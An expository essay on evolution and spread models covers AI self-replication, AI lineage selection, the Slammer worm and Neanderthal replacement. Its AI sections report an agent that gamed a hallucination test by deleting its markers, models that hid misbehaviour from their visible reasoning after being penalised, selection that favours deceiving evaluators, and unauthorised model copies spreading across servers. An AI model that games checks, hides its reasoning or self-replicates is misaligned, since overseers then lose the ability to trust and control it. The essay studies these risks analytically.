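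Larger models are expensive to reproduce by training. Hintze trained a new model on text generated by Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights. After 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the offspring copied the program almost perfectly, but its margin above guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. Training took about two days on a rented chip, at a cost of $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Better offspring, trained on 10 billion tokens, would take 10 to 16 days each. Producing 100 of them would take one consumer card about four and a half years.

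Finally, Hintze asked other models to write a self-replicating program. Five of nine flagship models and two of seven mid-sized open models wrote one whose offspring could also replicate. None of the 18 compressed models that ran on local hardware did. Of the four flagship models that failed, one was unavailable and a content filter blocked another. These success rates are weak evidence of whether a model could spread against its owner's wishes, because the environment supplied the hardware and ran every step.

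Hintze did not test copying a model's weights and then training the copy further, which is the method most like what AI companies do. The copy inherits what its parent learned. Biologists associate this kind of inheritance with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that giraffes had long necks because their ancestors stretched their necks to reach leaves and passed on the added length.

### Learning and deliberate search

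*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a simple model to examine how much faster a population adapts by inheriting learning than by waiting for selection. Individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only one action succeeds, the same one for everybody. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if it divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. At first, action A succeeds 40% of the time, and 40% of individuals choose it. Then its success rate rises to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage in which 60% choose A. Lo and Zhao ask how long the whole population takes to recover the growth it has lost.

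Under Darwinian evolution, no lineage changes its behaviour, so the rare lineage has to replace the common one. Its advantage is about 0.081 per generation, so it needs about ln(10,000)/0.081, or 114, generations just to become as common as the other lineage.

Under Lamarckian evolution, the common lineage also learns. In this example, each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap between the lineage's behaviour and the best behaviour. The growth lost because of the gap is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so the loss shrinks by 19% per generation and falls to 1% of its initial value after 22 generations.

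Lo and Zhao call the last mechanism agent-directed evolution. In this mechanism, the common lineage also tries out variants of its behaviour and keeps the best one before it learns. Each variant closes between zero and half of the gap.

| How the population adapts | Generations to recover 90% of the lost growth | Generations to recover 99% | Years to recover 99%, at three months per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
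| Selection alone | 125 | 145 | 36 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 11 | 22 | 5.5 |
| The same, plus one variant per generation | 3.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| The same, plus ten variants per generation | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

In this example, inherited learning produces faster long-run adaptation than selection alone only if it closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation.

Learning also prevents most of the replacement. The rival lineage loses its advantage as the common lineage learns the new behaviour, so the common lineage still makes up more than 99.9% of the population once it has learned it. A rapid change in how AI systems behave is therefore not evidence that one lineage is replacing another.

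Search can also move a lineage quickly in the wrong direction. Suppose the system evaluating the variants treats 55% as the best proportion instead of 60%. The common lineage then approaches 55% just as fast, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. Selection still favours the rare lineage, which has the right proportion, but its advantage is only about 0.005 per generation, so it needs about 1,800 generations to catch up. Selection takes longer to correct smaller evaluation errors.

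Lo and Zhao describe a real case of search exploiting a flawed evaluation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One agent got a perfect score on a test meant to detect invented tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

### AI systems that design their successors

Mutations in DNA are usually small and random, whereas an AI system that writes its own successor could change almost everything at once. This matters because a well-known result in biology, Fisher's fundamental theorem, assumes that offspring resemble their parents. If f is a type's fitness, the factor by which it multiplies per generation, and there is no mutation, average fitness rises in each generation by

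(variance of f)/(average of f).

If half of a population doubles each generation and the other half only replaces itself, the average growth factor is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. After one generation, the doubling type makes up two thirds of the population, so the average rises by 0.17, to 1.67.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with a branching tree of possible programs. Each program designs particular successors with certain probabilities, and people decide how much computing power those successors get, which determines the program's fitness. Fitness need not rise in this model, and it falls indefinitely if every program designs a slightly worse successor.

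A program's long-run success depends on the average factor by which all of its descendants multiply per generation, which Harris calls the lineage exponent. Suppose program X triples in the first generation, but its descendants multiply by only 1.1 per generation after that. Program Y multiplies by 1.2 in the first generation, and its descendants multiply by 1.3 per generation. X's lineage is far larger at first, but Y's overtakes it in the seventh generation and eventually dominates the population, so a company that compared only the current programs would pick the wrong one.

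Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which then produces only copies of itself. Locked copies preserve each success while other programs keep searching for better designs. Eventually they make up almost the whole population. Exact copying alone prevents evolution, but it makes progress reliable when some programs still design new successors.

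High fitness doesn't guarantee that a program is good for people. If humans evaluate the programs, and deceiving them adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests that developers could reduce this risk by allocating computing power according to objective results, such as performance on a well-defined task. This helps only if the task measures what people want. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent got its perfect score without deceiving any human evaluator. Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs don't adapt their designs to what other programs or people do.

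### Selfish or domesticated AI

Hendrycks expects selection to produce selfish AI, in part because competition may weaken safety measures. In his hypothetical example, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell them not to get caught. The agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they generally do better, and they spread. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, less altruistic ones from other developers outcompete them.

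AI populations seem to meet the conditions for selection. Lo and Zhao, citing Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) and others, note that AI lineages already replicate through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing power, capital and attention.

The word "selfish" has an unusually broad meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies it to any trait that expands AI's influence at the expense of humans, with or without malicious intent. An AI system that does a job so well that many people become unemployed is selfish in this sense, even if it follows every instruction. The broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfish AI, but it weakens the conclusion, because a selfish system need not deceive anyone or resist control, and people can lose influence without declining in number.

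The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that selection by humans resembles domestication. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that suited them, and developers and customers can likewise keep the AI systems that are useful and obedient. Harris's model similarly assumes that people decide which programs get computing power.

Domestication selects for traits that breeders want, which aren't always good for everyone else. Breeders produced fighting dogs, for example, and a company might prefer an agent that breaks the law profitably. Hendrycks's example therefore holds even if humans always decide which agents to keep, as long as some of those humans care more about profit than about the law.

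Breeders also need to see the trait they are selecting for. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving, but their reasoning no longer showed it. Selection against visible misbehaviour can thus produce systems that only look domesticated.

Domestication also depends on control over reproduction. Companies still have most of that control, because they own the chips and decide which models to run. Hintze's cost figures suggest that large models can't yet evolve on their own by training their offspring from scratch. So for now, Hendrycks and his critics disagree mostly about what companies will choose to copy, and whether customers and governments can make them choose differently.

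## How fast a growing population spreads across space and across networks

Most of the models so far treat a population as if all its members were in one place, where a newcomer competes with everyone at once. On a continent, a population with an advantage also has to spread, which can take as long as replacing its competitors in one place.

### The Fisher–KPP equation

In 1937 the British geneticist Ronald Fisher added movement to the equation for the spread of a favoured gene variant, in *The Wave of Advance of Advantageous Genes*. The Soviet mathematicians Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov studied the same kind of equation that year, so it bears all four names. For a population that spreads along a line, it is

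∂N/∂t = r × N × (1 − N/K) + D × ∂²N/∂x².

N is the number of members per kilometre at position x and time t. The first term on the right is Verhulst's logistic growth, where K is the carrying capacity per kilometre. The second term, diffusion, describes members moving at random in both directions. ∂²N/∂x² is positive where a place has fewer members than the average of the places on either side, so more members move in than out.

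The diffusion coefficient, D, measures how far members move. After t years, the typical distance from the starting point is √(2Dt). If D is 15 km² per year, this distance is 5.5 km after one year and 55 km after a hundred.

A population that starts at one point fills its surroundings and then advances as a front. Far ahead of the front there are so few members that crowding doesn't matter. Growth multiplies their density by e^(rt), while the fraction of members who have moved as far as x falls with distance as e^(−x²/(4Dt)). The edge of the population is roughly where these two effects cancel out:

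rt = x²/(4Dt), which gives x = 2√(rD) × t.

The front therefore moves at a speed of 2√(rD). K doesn't appear in this formula, so a richer environment supports more members behind the front without speeding up the front. *Dispersal Data and the Spread of Invading Organisms* (Kot, Lewis and van den Driessche, 1996) gives two conditions for ignoring crowding when calculating the speed. Members must always reproduce less in an occupied area than in an empty one, and they must not affect growth far away.

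If r is 0.03 per year and D is 15 km² per year, the front moves at 1.3 km a year and takes about 2,200 years to travel 3,000 km. The speed is proportional to the square root of r, so a population that grows four times as fast spreads only twice as fast.

Spreading by a front also slows the growth of the whole population. After 1,000 years, the population in this example fills a circle with a radius of 1,340 km. Over the next year the circle's area, and with it the population, grows by only 0.2%. People at the edge can still multiply at 3% a year, but almost everyone lives in places that are already full.

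For a gene variant, the advantage s replaces r. An advantage of 1% per generation of 25 years is 0.0004 per year, so with the same D the variant spreads 0.15 km a year and takes about 19,000 years to travel 3,000 km. That is close to the 23,000 years the variant takes to rise from 1% to 99% in a single place.

### The spread of farming in Europe

Archaeologists have tested the formula on the spread of farming from the Near East, which took more than 3,000 years to reach north-west Europe. In 1971 Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza collected radiocarbon dates from 53 early farming sites. They measured each site's distance from several possible starting points, such as Jericho, and fitted straight lines to the distances and dates. The fits gave an average speed of about 1 km a year, with correlations above 0.8, which suggests a fairly steady advance, as the equation predicts.

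*Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) repeated the analysis with 735 sites and found a speed of 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. Much of this range comes from the choice of which variable to predict. With the same dates and distances, predicting distance from date gave 0.71 km a year, and predicting date from distance gave 1.04.

The simple equation allows newborn children to set off across the continent at once. Fort and Méndez (1999), in *Time-Delayed Theory of the Neolithic Transition in Europe*, corrected for the years that children spend with their parents before moving away. With T as the generation time, the speed becomes

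2√(rD)/(1 + rT/2).

If T is 32 years, the front in the earlier example slows from 1.3 to 0.9 km a year and takes 3,300 years to travel 3,000 km.

Pinhasi and colleagues used anthropological studies to estimate growth rates (2.9% to 3.5% a year), generation times (29 to 35 years) and the distances people moved. With these inputs, the corrected formula predicts a spread of 0.6 to 1.1 km a year, which fits the archaeological range. Without the correction, it predicts 0.9 to 1.6 km a year.

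This is a real test, since none of the inputs came from the dates that the formula had to match, but it isn't a very demanding one. The predicted and observed ranges each span a factor of about two, and taking the square root shrinks the effect of errors in the inputs. If D were twice as large, the speed would rise by only 41%. Many other population models also predict a steady wave, as *Bayesian inference for a wavefront model of the Neolithisation of Europe* (2012) points out. Even with more data, nobody had substantially refined the original figure of about 1 km a year, according to *The Diffusion of Humans and Cultures in the Course of the Spread* (2017).

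The average also hides regional differences. Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza left out the Alps and the far north, where farming arrived late because farmers had to adapt it to local conditions. The advance also slowed in northern Europe, possibly because many hunter-gatherers already lived there and left less room for newcomers. The models in *Multiple Sources of the European Neolithic* suggest that a separate wave moved west through eastern Europe about 1,500 years before the one from the Near East. If so, a single line fitted to all the dates would combine two expansions.

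We can't tell from the speed whether farmers moved or hunter-gatherers copied their neighbours, because the same equation can describe the spread of an idea, with r as the rate at which people adopt it and D as a measure of how far apart teacher and learner live. An r of 0.3 and a D of 1.5 give the same speed as an r of 0.03 and a D of 15.

Pinhasi and colleagues favour migration partly because they knew of no model of copying that predicted the right speed, but the lack of such a model in 2005 is weak evidence that copying was unimportant. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* uses other kinds of evidence and concludes that there was little cultural transmission. The distinction matters because if hunter-gatherers had simply taken up farming, a way of life would have disappeared without one population replacing another.

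### Fronts that speed up or stall

In a diffusion model, the distances members travel follow a bell curve, so very long journeys are extremely rare. Kot and colleagues note that measurements usually show more long journeys than this. If the number of travellers falls slowly enough with distance, the front accelerates, because a few distant arrivals start new populations that send out travellers of their own.

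They demonstrated this with data from 1943 on marked fruit flies that experimenters had released and recaptured up to 380 metres away. Five curves could describe how far the flies had moved. In simulations where each fly had ten surviving offspring, the population spread less than 1 km in ten generations with the bell curve. The curve that fitted the data best had a longer tail, and with it the population spread 2.4 km in five generations and almost 11 km in ten.

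Most of that difference comes from journeys longer than any in the data. Kot and colleagues warn against extrapolating so far, and add that every real organism has a maximum range, so its front eventually moves at a constant speed. That speed can still be very high. In 1923 wheat stem rust, a fungus with airborne spores, moved north through North America at about 54 km a day. Two years later it appeared almost simultaneously along 970 km, perhaps after a single shower of spores.

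Fronts can also stall when a species can't grow in number at low density, for instance because individuals can't find mates. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. It violates the first condition for the speed formula, because members reproduce better with others around. The few individuals ahead of the front die out, so the front advances only if enough members move in from the crowded area behind it.

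In a simplified model by Kot and colleagues, a population dies out wherever its density is below a threshold and reaches carrying capacity within one generation everywhere else. The front advances if the threshold is less than half the carrying capacity, stops if it is exactly half, and retreats if it is more. To spread, the population also has to start on a large enough area. With one of the fruit-fly curves and a threshold of 20% of carrying capacity, the front advances 33 metres per generation if the population starts on a strip more than 18 metres wide. With a threshold of 40%, the front advances only 8 metres per generation, and the strip has to be more than 58 metres wide.

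An invasion that starts just above this minimum size spreads slowly at first and then speeds up, so acceleration doesn't prove that long jumps are occurring. Starlings and Japanese beetles both spread across eastern North America at an increasing rate, and Kot and colleagues think either long jumps or a start just above the minimum size could explain it.

### Distance on a network

Air travel makes long jumps routine, so a disease can reach another continent before it reaches a village nearby. Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, recovered a regular front by redefining distance. If P is the fraction of travellers leaving one place who go to another, the effective distance between them is

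d = 1 − ln P.

Suppose 1% of the passengers leaving city A fly directly to city C, which gives an effective distance of 5.6. Half of the passengers leaving A fly to city B, a major hub, and 30% of those leaving B fly to C. These two legs have effective distances of 1.7 and 2.2, so C is only 3.9 away from A through B. The logarithm allows the distances of the legs to be added, whereas probabilities have to be multiplied. The effective distance between two places is the length of the shortest route. It can differ by direction, because most passengers from a small town may fly to the nearest hub while few of the hub's passengers fly to the town.

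Brockmann and Helbing simulated a pandemic that started in Hong Kong and spread through 4,069 airports. Geographic distance explained 34% of the variation in arrival times, while effective distance explained 97%. The simulated travellers used the same connections that defined effective distance, so real epidemics are the more important test. For the 2009 influenza pandemic, geographic distance from Mexico explained only 4% of the variation in when 140 countries confirmed their first case. Effective distance had a clear linear relationship with arrival time, though with more scatter than in the simulation. The same was true of SARS in 2003.

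The arrival time is roughly the effective distance divided by a speed that depends on the disease and the overall amount of travel. Researchers can therefore predict relative arrival times for a new disease before they know how infectious it is. If the disease takes 40 days to reach a city at effective distance 8, it should take about 60 days to reach one at effective distance 12.

Brockmann and Helbing count only the most probable route to each place. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016) extends their method to include other routes. A bigger limitation is that some things spread only after several contacts, such as a product that people buy once enough of their friends have it. *Topological data analysis of contagion maps for examining spreading processes on networks* (2014) finds that the pattern of spread then depends strongly on how many contacts are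 needed. In such cases, a map of connections alone is not enough to predict who will adopt next.

### The Slammer worm

Computer networks remove most travel delay. The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers without permission, began spreading on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all, in countries from the United States to South Korea and Australia.

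The early spread closely followed a logistic curve, because the worm increasingly reached machines already infected or immune. If it had kept to this curve, it would have spread from one machine to 90% of 75,000 in under three minutes. But after about three minutes, growth slowed because the worm's traffic had filled so much of the available bandwidth that its copies were competing with each other for it.

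Copies of the Slammer worm competed with other internet traffic for bandwidth. The resulting congestion contributed to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, even though the worm contained no instructions to destroy anything.

An earlier worm, Code Red, took 37 minutes to double, about 260 times as long, but infected more than 359,000 machines. As in the Lotka–Volterra model, faster growth did not produce the larger population. The number of vulnerable machines acted as the carrying capacity.

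Network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. Only earlier action could have reduced the total. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months before, and the worm could not infect machines that had it installed.

### Machines that can run AI

Physical distance would slow the spread of an AI model as little as it slowed Slammer. Suppose a model's trillion weights are stored in a one-terabyte file. Sending the file over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, and sending it halfway around the world instead of across the street adds about a tenth of a second. If every machine with the file kept sending it to one new machine at a time at that speed, more than 1,000 machines would have it after ten rounds, which would take a little over two hours.

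However, a stored file becomes an AI instance only when a machine runs it. Running this model takes roughly a terabyte of fast memory, which in practice means a server with several specialised chips. An ordinary laptop could store part of the file but couldn't run the model at a useful speed. A model's hosts are the machines that can run it and that somebody either lets it use or fails to protect. The number of hosts limits the spread of copies.

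Suppose there are 10,000 suitable servers, and the number running a model doubles every day while most servers are free. Logistic growth from one server to 99% of them takes about 20 days. If the number doubled every hour, it would take about 20 hours, and the final number would be the same. After that, the lineage could grow only as fast as the number of suitable servers.

In commercial deployment, the owners of the machines agree to run the model. Copying the file takes a tiny fraction of the total time, because customers first have to test the model, agree on a price and adapt their own systems. Distance here depends on commercial ties, so a model offered by a large cloud provider is close to all of that provider's customers, just as a city with direct flights from a hub is close to the hub. Adoption can also have a threshold, if companies wait until others in their industry have tried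 the model. A product could then stall after a few early sales, even if it would do well once it was common.

Commercial deployment can also raise its own limit, since paying customers give owners a reason to buy more chips. Unauthorised copies use machines that somebody else paid for, which gives nobody a reason to build more. But a copy that earned money and found someone willing to rent it servers could help finance new machines.

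Unauthorised copies also face removal. Suppose each copy reaches b new hosts per day while most hosts are free, and owners remove a fraction m of copies per day. The copies then settle at a fraction 1 − m/b of the hosts, the same result as for the stronger species on a shore that storms keep clearing. If b is 0.1 and m is 0.05, they end up on half the hosts. If owners detect copies sooner and m rises to 0.2, the copies die out, even though most machines are still unprotected. Protecting machines in advance reduces the number of hosts and makes the remaining ones harder to find.

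These rates are invented for illustration. A large model is probably easier to notice than Slammer was, because it ties up expensive chips that the owner wants to use. Its file also takes minutes to send rather than a fraction of a second. Owners would therefore have more time to respond, but perhaps not enough for a person to make each decision.

The number of hosts limits how many instances can run, but not where they can act. An instance in one data centre can use a computer on another continent over the internet without copying itself there.

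## Simulations of the replacement of Neanderthals

Early farmers left hundreds of sites that archaeologists can date, but the replacement of the Neanderthals left far fewer traces. Researchers have tried to fill the gaps with more than a dozen models, which differ on the cause. In some, modern humans have an advantage. In others they have none, and in a few they play no part.

### What a model has to explain

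For about 350,000 years, Neanderthals were the only humans in Europe. Modern humans arrived about 45,000 years ago, and by about 40,000 years ago the Neanderthals had largely disappeared. Estimates of how long the two populations overlapped vary. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (Shultz, Montrey and Shultz, 2018) mentions the more common figure of about 10,000 years as well as a shorter estimate of 2,600 to 5,400. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) uses 12,000 years for Europe and the Levant together. According to *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution*, some Neanderthals survived in southern Iberia until about 36,000 years ago, but other researchers attribute such late dates to contaminated samples.

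There were never many Neanderthals. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates of 5,000 to 70,000 people at any one time. Most people outside Africa get 1% to 4% of their DNA from Neanderthals, with recent estimates near 2%, so Neanderthals and modern humans must have had some children together.

The decline could have been slow. If there were 70,000 Neanderthals and their number fell by 0.22% a year, the last one would have died after about 5,000 years. To reproduce the extinction, a model only has to include something that keeps deaths slightly above births for that long, and many things could have done so.

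### Small advantages in survival

Later writers often credit the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow with showing in 1989 that a 2% difference in mortality could eliminate the Neanderthals in about 30 generations. This is much faster than a selection coefficient of 2% would allow. At that rate, the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals grows only 1.8-fold in 30 generations, which takes modern humans from 50% of the combined population to 64%. The ratio takes about 350 generations to grow a thousandfold.

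The likely explanation is that people face the risk of death every year, not once per generation. Suppose 4% of Neanderthals die each year. If "2% lower" means that 3.92% of modern humans die, the ratio takes about 8,600 years to change a thousandfold, much as with s = 2%. If it means two percentage points lower, so that 2% of modern humans die, the change takes about 350 years, or 14 generations. For the change to take 30 generations of 25 years, the difference has to be about 0.9 percentage points a year. Zubrow's figure is therefore plausible if the difference is in percentage points per year, but 0.9 points is a large advantage, since it would cut the death rate in this example by almost a quarter.

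Flores (1998), in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, worked in the opposite direction, from the time to the advantage. With N Neanderthals and H modern humans, the equations are

dN/dt = N × (b − m)

dH/dt = H × (b − q × m).

Both groups have the same birth rate, b, which falls as the total population grows. The Neanderthals' death rate is m, and modern humans' is a slightly smaller q × m. The birth rate drops out of the ratio, which leaves

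N/H = (N₀/H₀) × e^(−(1 − q)mt).

Flores took 1/((1 − q)m) as the extinction time, set it to 5,000 to 10,000 years, and assumed an average life of 30 to 40 years. This gives a q between 0.992 and 0.997, so in this model modern humans needed a death rate only 0.3% to 0.8% lower than the Neanderthals' to replace them in that time.

But after this "extinction time" the ratio has fallen by a factor of only 2.7. If the two groups started out equal, Neanderthals still make up 27% of the population. A thousandfold fall takes 6.9 times as long, or 35,000 to 69,000 years. For that fall to take 5,000 to 10,000 years, the death rate would have to be about 2% to 5.5% lower, which is still a small advantage but several times the one Flores reported.

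Archaeologists would struggle to detect the advantage in these models. Trinkaus (2011), in *Late Pleistocene adult mortality patterns and modern human establishment*, compared the ages at which adult Neanderthals and early modern humans died and found little difference, but that doesn't rule the advantage out. If 4% of adult Neanderthals and 3% of adult modern humans died each year, 55% of the Neanderthals and 45% of the modern humans would die between the ages of 20 and 40. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 400 adult skeletons from each group, and a difference as small as Flores's would take far more.

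### Culture that grows with the population

Both these models treat the advantage as fixed. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adds each population's level of culture to the Lotka–Volterra competition model. Better tools and hunting methods let a population grow, and a larger population can maintain more elaborate tools and methods. A small founding group can therefore displace a larger resident population if its culture is far enough ahead when it arrives.

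As a simplified example, suppose a region supports 1,000 Neanderthals and both groups need exactly the same things. A few modern humans arrive with tools that would let the region support 1,100 of them, so they can increase even though the region is full of Neanderthals. If their tools never improve, the total population settles at 1,100. With r = 0.02 per year, the Neanderthals then shrink by 0.2% a year. If modern humans instead develop better tools as their numbers grow, and the region can then support 1,500 people, the Neanderthals shrink by 1% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold decline takes about 700 years instead of 3,450.

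The feedback can also keep newcomers out. The first arrivals die out if their tools would support only 950 people, even if a larger group would have developed the better tools.

Feldman told Stanford News that modern humans therefore did not necessarily need a genetic change in the brain (*Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers*). In the model, however, they still start with a higher level of culture. Most archaeologists agree with that assumption, but Gilpin and colleagues acknowledge that a sizable minority do not.

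### Migration and chance

In Kolodny and Feldman's model, neither group has an advantage. Europe has room for a fixed number of bands. At each step, one band chosen at random dies out, and a copy of another band takes its place. The copy usually comes from within Europe but occasionally from Africa, where everyone is a modern human. If modern humans die out in Europe, others later arrive from Africa, but the Neanderthals have no population elsewhere that could resettle Europe. One-way migration thus guarantees that modern humans eventually replace them.

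If Europe has room for 100 bands, each arriving band's descendants have about a 1 in 100 chance of taking over. Many attempts fail before one succeeds, so Kolodny and Feldman checked whether the model is too slow to fit the archaeological record. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, they would reject the model only if territories changed hands less often than about once in 500 years, or 24 times in 12,000 years.

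If the overlap lasted only 2,600 to 5,400 years, 24 changes would require a new band about every 110 to 225 years. Between 11% and 23% of territories would then change hands each generation. Kolodny and Feldman cite rates of 2% to 30% for recent traditional societies, but those societies were mostly settled farmers in much larger groups. The shorter overlap makes the model harder to defend but does not refute it.

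Shultz and colleagues simulated the replacement with and without an advantage for modern humans. Their model has 100 bands in a line, with Neanderthals on one side and modern humans on the other. Whenever a band at the border dies, its two neighbours compete for its place. If modern humans win 50% of these contests, the two groups are equally likely to take over, and replacement takes about 250,000 steps. If they win 55%, they almost always take over, in about 50,000 steps. For replacement to fit into 10,000 years, the average band can last 20 years with the advantage but only 4 without it, so Shultz and colleagues conclude that chance alone was too slow.

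This conclusion depends heavily on arranging the bands in a line. A band in their model has a 1% chance of dying at each step, so each band is replaced about 2,500 times in 250,000 steps. When bands can spread anywhere in Europe, as in the main version of Kolodny and Feldman's model, a successful newcomer takes over 100 territories after the band in each has been replaced only about 100 times. A real map lies somewhere between these extremes.

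Shultz and colleagues also argue that modern humans replaced Neanderthals, Denisovans and archaic humans in Africa, and that chance alone would produce three wins out of three only 12.5% of the time. That figure assumes each side was equally likely to win. Suppose instead that migration is rare and goes both ways, and that Africa has three times as many bands as Europe. Then three times as many bands leave Africa as enter it, and each is three times as likely to take over its destination as a band going the other way. The odds are therefore 9 to 1 in favour of modern humans, which is a 90% chance of winning. If the same odds applied in all three cases, modern humans would win all three 73% of the time.

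The disagreement is about what counts as an advantage. Shultz and colleagues regard one-way migration and a larger population as unstated advantages, because it is otherwise hard to explain why only one group could settle in the other's territory. Kolodny and Feldman attribute the difference in population size to conditions in Africa and Europe, such as ice ages that may have reduced the number of Neanderthals.

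### Small populations that decline by themselves

Vaesen and colleagues left modern humans out of their simulations. They gave Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, which make a population grow by about 0.8% a year, and then added the problems that small populations face. Inbreeding alone endangered only populations as small as 50.

Allee effects, which can also stall a spreading front, were much more dangerous. Besides mates, people in a small population may lack help with hunting and childcare. In this model, the fraction of women who give birth each year is

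p × N/(N + A),

where p is the fraction in a very large population, N is the number of people and A is the strength of the Allee effect. If N equals A, women have half as many children as in a large population. Vaesen and colleagues set p at 0.33, or one birth about every three years. With A at 301, a starting population of 1,000 died out within 10,000 years in all ten runs. At that strength, the average interval between births is initially about four years, well within the range of 2.3 to 5.4 years among recent hunter-gatherers.

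However, no one has estimated A for humans, and the fatal value of A rises with population size. For 70,000 people, the fatal birth interval is 3.84 years, which requires an A of about 19,000. Women in a population of 19,000 would have half as many children as women in a large one. This is hard to believe unless Neanderthals were so scattered that most never met each other.

The timing is also a problem, because Neanderthals had lived in small populations for hundreds of thousands of years. If they had been equally likely to die out at any time in 350,000 years, the chance of their dying out within 5,000 years of modern humans' arrival would be about 1 in 70. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans contributed by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them from each other. This makes the timing less of a coincidence, but it also gives modern humans a role in the extinction.

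In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) asked how small a drop in fertility could have led to the Neanderthals' extinction. They started their simulation with 35,000 women in three regions and used birth and death rates that varied randomly from year to year but kept the population roughly stable on average. They then permanently reduced the fertility of women aged 18 to 20.

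| Fall in young women's fertility | Runs in which Neanderthals died out | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | not reported |
| 2.7% | 53% | 11,200 years |
| 5% | 75% | 7,100 years |
| 8% | 93% | 4,800 years |

Since most births are to older women, a 2.7% fall in the birth rate among the youngest reduces each woman's lifetime births by only about 0.4%. A 0.4% fall in infant survival had about the same effect, as expected. But Degioanni and colleagues report that a 5% fall in infant survival wiped out the population in 20 years. That can't be right, because at the model's survival rates, more than half of the adults would still be alive after 20 years even if nobody had children. Judging by their other results, extinction would take about 1,000 years.

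They also count a population as extinct once it falls below 5,000, because they assume it can't recover. That is the low end of the estimates for the whole Neanderthal population. If those estimates are right, Neanderthals survived for a very long time at about the size at which the model counts them as extinct.

### Absorption by interbreeding

Neanderthals could also have disappeared as a separate group while their descendants lived on. Amadei and colleagues modelled this in 2025, and Edwards describes their work in *A Math Equation May Help Solve the Neanderthal Extinction Mystery*. In the model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly joined Neanderthal populations and had children with them. Modern human genes almost completely replaced Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years, even though neither group had an advantage.

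If newcomers contribute a fraction m of the genes in each generation, the Neanderthal fraction after t generations is (1 − m)^t. It falls to 2% in 10,000 years if m is about 1%, and in 30,000 years if m is about 0.3%. In a population of 5,000, these rates correspond to roughly 50 and 16 newcomers per generation. To reach 2% within an overlap of 2,600 to 5,400 years, m would have to be about 2% to 4%.

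*Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change* (ASU News) describes an earlier simulation with a similar result, in which both groups roamed more widely each year and the more numerous modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals over 1,500 generations. *Interbreeding conditions for explaining Neandertal DNA in living humans* (2011) considers models with and without an advantage and argues for the one without, partly because the two groups lived in the Middle East for so long.

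If absorption explained the replacement, the last Neanderthals would have had a lot of modern human ancestry. Geneticists have sequenced several Neanderthals from the final millennia in Europe and found no sign of recent modern human ancestors. Absorption is therefore an unlikely explanation for the replacement in Europe, though it may have happened elsewhere.

### Climate and geography

Other models put both groups on a map with a changing climate. Axel Timmermann's 2020 simulation includes migration, interbreeding and competition for food. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* reports that only competition, not abrupt climate shifts or interbreeding, could reproduce the Neanderthals' rapid disappearance between 43,000 and 38,000 years ago. This is stronger evidence than a model that tries a single cause, because the simulation also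 tested alternatives. But it doesn't rule out causes that weren't tested, such as disease.

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, reconstructed the climates in which each group lived. They found that Neanderthals' range shrank southwards as modern humans expanded, even though the climate would have let Neanderthals stay. More recently, *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* linked the two groups' coexistence to how many plant-eating animals the land could support. If that link holds, an average for all of Europe may combine quick replacements in some regions with long coexistence in others.

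A simulation that uses a detailed map can still lead to a wrong conclusion. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion*, a spatial simulation study from 2004, concluded that the two groups had interbred extremely rarely or not at all. In 2010, the Neanderthal genome showed that they had interbred.

### Opposite causes with the same outcome

*Stanford scientists link Neanderthal extinction to human diseases* (Stanford News) describes a model in which diseases first kept Neanderthals and modern humans apart for tens of thousands of years and then helped modern humans spread. *Were Neanderthals responsible for their own extinction?* (Rubio-Campillo and Agusti, 2017) proposes cannibalism among Neanderthals as another explanation.

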